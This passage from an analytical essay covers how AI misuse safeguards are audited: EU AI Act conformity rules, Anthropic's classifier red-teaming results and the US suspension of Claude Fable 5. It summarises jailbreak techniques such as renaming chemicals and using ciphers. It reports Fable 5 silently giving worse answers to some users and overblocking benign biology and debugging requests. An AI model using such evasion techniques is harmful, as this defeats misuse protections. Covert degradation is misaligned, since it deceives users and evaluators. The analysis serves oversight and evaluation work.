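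Recital 73 comes closest to describing a hard block. Under this recital, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that a system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The pump's cap would be such a constraint if the dosing model could not change it, but a separate trained detector would also fit the wording if the dosing model could not switch it off. The recital doesn't specify whether people must write the constraint or an algorithm can learn it.

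These provisions all permit deterministic controls, but none contains a general requirement to use one. A provider can satisfy the Act with learned safeguards alone if they reduce the risk enough.

### Who inspects the system

For seven of the eight high-risk areas that the Act lists, including public benefits and the administration of justice, Article 43 does not require anyone outside the company to inspect a system before its release. Instead, the provider follows Annex VI, which requires it to verify its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and check that its design process and monitoring after release are consistent with that documentation. The company therefore chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Authorities can investigate later, when people are already using the system.

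Biometrics is the exception. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the system.

The insulin pump's manufacturer follows the procedure in medical device law, and that procedure also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

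Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and, as far as its task requires, has full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying that the system conforms, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

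This order suits a written rule. If the documentation sets out the pump's cap, the notified body can read it on the first day and then test whether the pump applies it. With a classifier, the delay in getting the parameters matters less for an ordinary accuracy test than for red-teaming. The parameters explain little, and the notified body can learn more about accuracy by running its own cases. In red-teaming, a tester who has the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input will move the score most, while a tester without them has to search by trial and error. An attacker who obtained a copy of the model would have that advantage over an assessor who lacked the parameters.

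Some of the annex's provisions make audits harder to game. A provider must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which limits shopping around for a lenient one. But the declaration doesn't cover the provider's private tests, so the provider could still put only its best result in the documentation. After issuing a certificate, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management system and may test the AI system again.

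A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The notified body then approves a range of future behaviour, most of which it can't have tested. A written cap outside the learning part of the system would not change as the system learns.

The Omnibus also adds a list of codes that define which systems a notified body may assess, because different techniques require different expertise. Expert systems and other symbolic AI have their own code. Conventional machine learning has five, including one each for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video. Generative AI has another, and agentic AI comes under emerging technologies. An organisation competent to examine an expert system's rules therefore can't assume it may also assess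 a classifier.

### Standards and the new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as public benefits and biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as the pump. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council said the delay was needed mainly because the standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

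Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard could specify how to measure it. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities also presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

The Commission announced the first of these standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Such a standard can help an assessor judge how a company organises its work, but not how many dangerous doses a safeguard may miss. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to make the development of AI standards more transparent.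 If assessors end up using the standards to decide what to accept, the public has good reason to want to know who is writing them.

The postponement also gives companies more time to avoid the requirements. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The clause gives other providers a reason to release a system early and then leave it unchanged. A manufacturer that later wanted to add a safeguard would have to ask whether it was a significant change that brought the whole system under the Act.

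### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole, must evaluate the model and reduce the risk, but the model doesn't have to pass a conformity assessment before release. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with these duties.

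Companies that sign the code commit to safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. Examples in the code include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring or filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A company can build those filters from written rules, learned classifiers or both. Signatories also commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none.

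The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes another commitment, under which a signatory must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The signatory must also describe this arrangement in its safety framework. This could help an outside examiner of a classifier find out who chose its threshold and who was supposed to question the choice.

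The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission judges it adequate, but the Omnibus confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission enforces these duties itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

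### Should the law favour one technique?

The best argument for letting providers choose their safeguards is that some harms can't be described in a rule. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider avoids the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus gives refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers, filters and usage restrictions as examples. Under the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

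Nobody could write a readable rule that recognises such an image from its pixels. A provider could write a rule that rejects every uploaded photograph of a person, but that would also block much lawful editing. If the law had required a written rule, many providers would probably have added a list of forbidden words. Users could get around the list by rewording their requests, as David C warned about filters against prompt injection, but the provider could still tell an inspector that it had the required control.

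An assessor needs something definite to verify, but the Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which leave a lot to judgement. Under Annex VI, the provider makes that judgement itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want policymakers to mandate external monitoring and mechanisms that fail safe. The Act mentions similar measures but mostly leaves them optional. A company that omits them only has to argue that its other measures are good enough, and with a classifier that argument rests on tests the company may have designed itself.

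The Act also treats written rules and machine learning differently. Its definition of AI leaves out most written rules, its data requirements are lighter for systems developed without training, and its codes for notified bodies separate expert systems from machine learning. Each distinction affects how much scrutiny a system gets or who carries it out, but none requires a provider to give the assessor a control that is easier to check.

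The EU's trading rules can name specific controls because every order has a price and a quantity. The AI Act covers systems as different as insulin pumps and software for judges, so a single list of hard limits would fit few of them. Such limits would fit better in standards for particular products. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together. It also exempts machinery from most of the Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028. For a robot arm that works beside people, those requirements could include a maximum speed and force that the learned controller cannot change, and an inspector could check both with instruments.

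## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: how a learned safeguard is measured

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, uses learned classifiers to block answers that would help someone make a nerve agent. Unlike the speed of a robot arm, the danger of an answer can't be measured with an instrument. Anthropic tests the classifiers mainly by paying people to try to defeat them, and its published results are detailed enough to show what an auditor could conclude from this kind of evidence.

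### From a written constitution to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The developers start with a constitution, a plain-language list of content that the model may and may not provide. For chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers also learn to recognise disguised requests. They add harmless examples to reduce false positives, then train two classifiers on all this material. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of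 a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that when classifiers read requests and answers separately, attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the request. Their new system therefore judges both together, in two stages to save money.

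The first stage is a probe, which reuses numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes. At each token the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*).

Here *ψ* is the list of Claude's activations (the numbers it computes internally), *W* and *b* are weights that the probe learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores of recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

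In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where a separate classifier built on a small Claude model reads the whole exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the first stage only escalates, its false alarms use computing time but do not by themselves lead to a refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% for one of its larger models, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

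### What an auditor can read

An auditor can read the constitution, the thresholds and the formula that combines the two scores, and can also inspect how the developers set the thresholds. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping added refusals within fixed limits, such as 0.5% on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

Reading a classifier's constitution does not establish how the classifier will treat a particular request. A bank's software executes its deposit rule, but a constitutional classifier does not use its constitution when it runs. The constitution only guided the writing of the training examples, and the classifier may have learned a category too broadly or too narrowly from them. Reading the constitution is therefore a good way to find design mistakes, such as a missing category, but not mistakes in how the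 classifier operates.

The probe's formula is simple enough that an auditor could print every weight and redo the calculation by hand. But each weight multiplies an activation that has no agreed meaning, unlike the age or number of prior offences in a CORELS rule, so the auditor could not tell from the printout why the probe flagged a conversation.

Anthropic substantially changed a constitution in August 2026. At launch, Claude Fable 5's safeguards had diverted almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from restricted content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. An auditor who compared the old and new constitutions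 could see which topics Anthropic meant to allow, but could not have calculated the 85% reduction from the text.

### The 2025 tests

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively participated. They had to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of such questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic cites "over 3,000 hours". Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

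The prototype that participants attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, probably too much for a commercial product. The developers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. The participants who spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype never attacked this version, so an auditor can't treat the 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase as results for the same system.

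A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to testing both qualities together. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people who passed at least one of the challenge's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

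Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after spotting an attack. The grader makes less difference if the real attacker is a chemist who can judge an answer without one.

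The developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. They assume for illustration that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But an attacker who already knows seven of the steps needs only three answers, and the chance rises to 0.6³, or about 22%. Universal jailbreaks are therefore a reasonable measure of the danger from novices, but Willison's objection is stronger for attackers with some training.

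The scoring also needs an audit, because the grader was itself a language model. It compared each answer with a checklist of points from an unprotected model's answer. In the first test, participants scored mostly by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting answers so long that they covered many points by chance. Those scores probably exaggerate the classifiers' failures. In the public challenge, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

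### The 2026 tests

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities in each. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
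|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions.

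The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores queries without acting on the scores. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes every query the system flagged. Some of those may have been harmful, so the share of harmless queries flagged could be slightly lower.

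The announcement also describes the figure as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38 points from 2025, a statistically insignificant result from a small sample. The drop is about a third when the baseline is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

An average over all traffic also does not show who gets refused. Suppose 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology, and all refusals occur on those queries. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of chemistry and biology queries are refused.

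### What one weakness in 198,000 queries proves

No tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. By the rule of three, the rate of such attacks is below 3/198,000, or about 1.5 per 100,000 queries, with 95% confidence.

The rule needs a small change for high-risk vulnerabilities, because the testers found one. If λ is the number that testers would find on average in a campaign of this size, the chance of finding one or none is approximately

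e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

This equals 5% when λ is 4.74, so the upper bound is 4.74/198,000, or 2.4 per 100,000 queries. That is higher than the rate of 1.87 measured for the oldest system in the table. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result favours the new system, but 12% is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The table gives almost no evidence that adding the probe made the two-stage system more robust, since at the rate measured before the probe was added, testers would have found one or none nearly half the time.

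These calculations treat each query as an independent draw from the attacks the system will meet. But a tester may send hundreds of variations on one idea that isn't working, and together those are more like a single trial. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two-stage systems, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

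The result looks very different when measured per determined attacker instead of per query. The 1,736 hours of testing amount to about 58 efforts of 30 hours each, the time that the one discovery took. If none of those efforts produced an attack that answered all eight questions, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 5% per effort. At 5%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of twenty attackers, each working separately for 30 hours, succeeds. The 30-hour figure is rough because it rests on a single discovery. But a regulator would care more that the chance of success could be as high as one in twenty per serious attempt than that the same campaign gives 1.5 in 100,000 per query.

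The bound per query can be badly misleading, as it was for the two-stage system without a probe. Testers in the reward scheme sent that system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets the model to answer every question. That would put the rate of such jailbreaks below about 0.5 per 100,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the scheme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced that it had defeated Anthropic's deployed classifiers with an automated attack.

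### Hours of testing as audit evidence

Hours of red-teaming are better evidence of how much effort an attack takes than of whether one exists. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But for biological misuse, its experts needed 40 times as long to find one in a newer model as in a model released six months earlier. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown this improvement, because both models would have failed.

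*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from the time attackers need. The developer first estimates the risk of harm if nobody could use its AI assistant. It then estimates the risk with the assistant available, using red-teaming results to work out how much time attackers would need and comparing this with how much they would be willing to spend. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that the assistant adds. An auditor can challenge each number separately, which is more useful than having only a total of hours. The method's weak point is that people can share jailbreaks. The first attacker may need 30 hours to find a working prompt, but anyone he shares it with needs only a few minutes, until the developer notices and blocks it. The estimate therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds, so an auditor would have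 to test that too.

To compare hours of testing, an auditor also needs to know who the testers were, what tools and feedback they had, how much they could earn and which version they attacked. Anthropic offered a maximum reward of $35,000 in the 2026 tests. That may attract good freelance testers, but their results are weak evidence of what a well-funded weapons programme could do.

Automation makes red-teaming hours even harder to interpret, because a program can try more in an hour than a person can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the reward schemes it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. A repeatable attack like this would let an auditor compare versions on equal terms. But a company could train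 its classifiers against its own attack program until they passed, so the auditor would also need attacks that the company had not seen.

Even a thorough attack on a classifier doesn't establish that it is running everywhere it should. During the first 2025 test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed a much larger gap. The classifiers had not run on those chats for about eleven months, from May 2025. The gap resembles TD Bank's unmonitored transfers, and red-teaming the protected products would not have revealed it. An auditor could look for such gaps with little effort by listing every route to the model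 and sending one blatantly forbidden request through each.

### A keyword list for the same task

The simplest written rule for this task would be a list of forbidden words, the kind of filter that David C warned developers about. In their 2025 comparison, Sharma and colleagues measured their classifiers against language models prompted to do the same job, not against such a list. The published attacks still give a good idea of how a list would perform.

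One of the most successful methods in the public challenge replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Others used ciphers and encodings, and participants in the earlier test reworded their questions. Any of these methods can remove the words that a list of forbidden terms would look for, so a list would let through many attempts that a classifier might catch. A list would also mostly duplicate the model's safety training, which already stops many blunt requests. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the earlier test, about 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

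A list would also produce false positives that a classifier can avoid. If it contained "mustard gas", it would block a student's essay on the First World War. Adding the names of common laboratory chemicals would raise its coverage, but it would then block the high-school chemistry that Anthropic's constitution expressly permits. The launch of Fable 5 gives some idea of how such breadth affects users, although classifiers rather than a list were responsible. They sent nearly all biology questions to the less capable model, often including questions about symptoms or lab results.

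### AISI's principles as an audit standard

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is more useful to an auditor than a list of forbidden words. Under these principles, a developer should first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It should then list its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next, it should document evidence that the safeguards are effective, some of it gathered or assessed by outside organisations, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, it should explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, ideally in a document that outsiders can review. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of specific questions.

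Companies can evidently work this way. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards follows a similar order: a threat model, a safeguards plan, an analysis of how effective the safeguards are, and a judgement of whether they are sufficient.

The statement of requirements would help an auditor most, because it determines which tests count. If skilled jailbreakers try and fail to win a reward for breaking the classifier, that is strong evidence that the developer has met a commitment to stop novices, but much weaker evidence that it has met a commitment to stop experts with a large budget.

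But the principles leave too much to the developer to serve as an audit standard, because the developer writes the requirements and decides whether it has met them. The AI Act's self-assessment procedure has the same fault. The choice of definition can also change a result. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but their main result counts only attacks that got answers to all eight. The serious weakness they found in the final system yielded answers to six or seven, so it would arguably count as universal under the footnote. A regulator could require developers to record their criteria before testing starts and to hand over the results of every test, including those outside the main reward scheme.

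A regulator would also have to guarantee testers access to models. AISI can test a model before release only if the developer lets it, whereas a US bank can't exclude its examiners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported in September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time.

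## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a government judges a classifier

According to Anthropic, US officials helped test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its release on 9 June 2026. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department restricted the model because researchers had found a way past those safeguards. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, and users regained access the next day. The government and the company argued about the facts and also about what counted as a failed safeguard, since there was no agreed standard for that.

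### From release to suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public, so it added classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

Those classifiers were important because the model was skilled at finding software flaws, and attackers could use that skill as well as defenders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla used a preview version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one Firefox release. An older Anthropic model had helped it find 22 for an earlier release, though this wasn't a controlled comparison.

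On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before general release. Officials later complained that Anthropic had not honoured it. But the order was only a week old when Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic could not have given 30 days' access under it without delaying the release. The company says the government explicitly approved the release.

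On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The written order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

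### A rule that Anthropic could not apply

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not mention jailbreaks or classifiers' error rates. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

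As a written rule, the order was about as clear as the requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Anyone could read it and tell whether it covered a particular user. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension reached everyone the order covered, but every American user was a false positive. TD Bank's country scenarios had similarly failed because the bank's records gave the wrong destination for some wires.

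Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two presidents, thinks the administration wanted to block everyone and used export controls because they were the legal tool available. If so, the rule worked as intended, though its purpose was not clear from its wording.

The government first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give access to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) reports that the permission covered organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic could apply this rule because it knows which organisations hold accounts, and an auditor could compare the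 list with the access logs. Neither check would show what a listed organisation's employees did with the model.

### What should count as failure

The government published little about its technical reasons, so most of them come from anonymous officials. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Taken literally, that complaint would require safeguards that nobody can circumvent. Another source familiar with the government's thinking gave a more modest reason, saying the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report. A company can meet that standard because it depends on how the company responds to a jailbreak, not on whether one exists. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

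Officials also had reason to worry about more than the particular answers Amazon had obtained. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the danger is the model behind the classifiers, and a good enough bypass would give the public access to Mythos. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention in another technology.

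The two sides also had little trust in each other. The White House said Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had revoked the company's access without any threat of export controls.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any developer, as it had warned at launch. It aimed to make narrow jailbreaks the only easy ones and to catch the rest through monitoring. It added that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company.

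Other tests support Anthropic on this point. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available during the dispute. According to Anthropic's own documentation, AISI had also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one.

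In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. Requiring an unbreakable guardrail before release is therefore unreasonable. But the proof shows only that a bypass exists, and a regulator also needs to know how long it takes to find and how much harm it allows.

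Anthropic also argued that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

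This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. If the vulnerabilities in the test were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and the test couldn't show what Fable 5 would do with the same prompts on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. To settle the question, an independent tester would have to apply the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos is known to find. CNAS recommends a similar approach, in which government testers would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and run them against models from several companies.

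### What settled the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

By the rule of three, about 300 random attempts without a success would support a figure of 99%. The remaining 1% still matters if an attacker can keep trying, although Anthropic could notice repeated attempts because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. The figure also covers only one technique, and an attacker who knows that the classifier blocks it will try another.

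The government's tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* under the centre's new name, includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, but not approving or blocking releases. The June executive order also divided responsibility for testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving CAISI the central role.

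Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not say this in its announcement. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's updates includes no report on Fable 5, so outsiders can't check what CAISI tested, how long it spent or what it found.

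If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its tests do not explain why the government suspended the model with those safeguards and allowed it with the new ones. The new classifier fixed the reported weakness, but Anthropic also changed how it would work with the government. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff help the government's evaluators. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, without giving an error rate that other companies could aim for.

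### The safety margin and its costs

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin, Anthropic's name for the harmless or low-risk requests that a classifier is designed to block so that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. A "dual use" request is one that could help either an attacker or a defender.

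| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from false positives |

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a request to write an exploit normally scores 0.8. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score to 0.5. If the classifier blocks requests that score above 0.7, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block it, but would also block a programmer's ordinary debugging question that scores 0.45.

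When a classifier blocks a request like that programmer's, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. This makes little difference for many questions, but people who defend computer systems lose access to Fable 5 for some of the work it does best. Resilient Cyber's writer was moved to Opus 4.8 while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks. Anthropic blocks high-risk dual-use work even for professionals, and says it will do so until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors. A written rule about who may make these requests could eventually replace some of the classifier's guesses about their purpose.

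The margin also makes it harder to count failures. Anthropic regards the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, because they elicited only behaviour that was inside the margin or ambiguously harmful. Each was a miss under the classifier's decision rule, but a miss inside the margin may do no harm. An auditor can accept that distinction if the company wrote down the boundary between the margin and the danger before anyone attacked the model. Otherwise the company could set the boundary afterwards so that whatever the attacker obtained fell inside the margin.

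### A safeguard that users could not see

Under one of its safeguards, Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to users who asked for help with training advanced language models, without telling them. Critics objected that they could no longer trust the model or benchmark it properly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic agreed to move such users openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

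Silent degradation makes evasion harder, but it can mislead an examiner. Someone measuring how well Fable 5 could help with AI research would have recorded the degraded answers as the limit of the model's ability. Disclosing the safeguard only to auditors would not have satisfied the critics, including outside researchers who wanted to test the model themselves.

### Scoring a jailbreak

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and governments can at least argue about the same quantity. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

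- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

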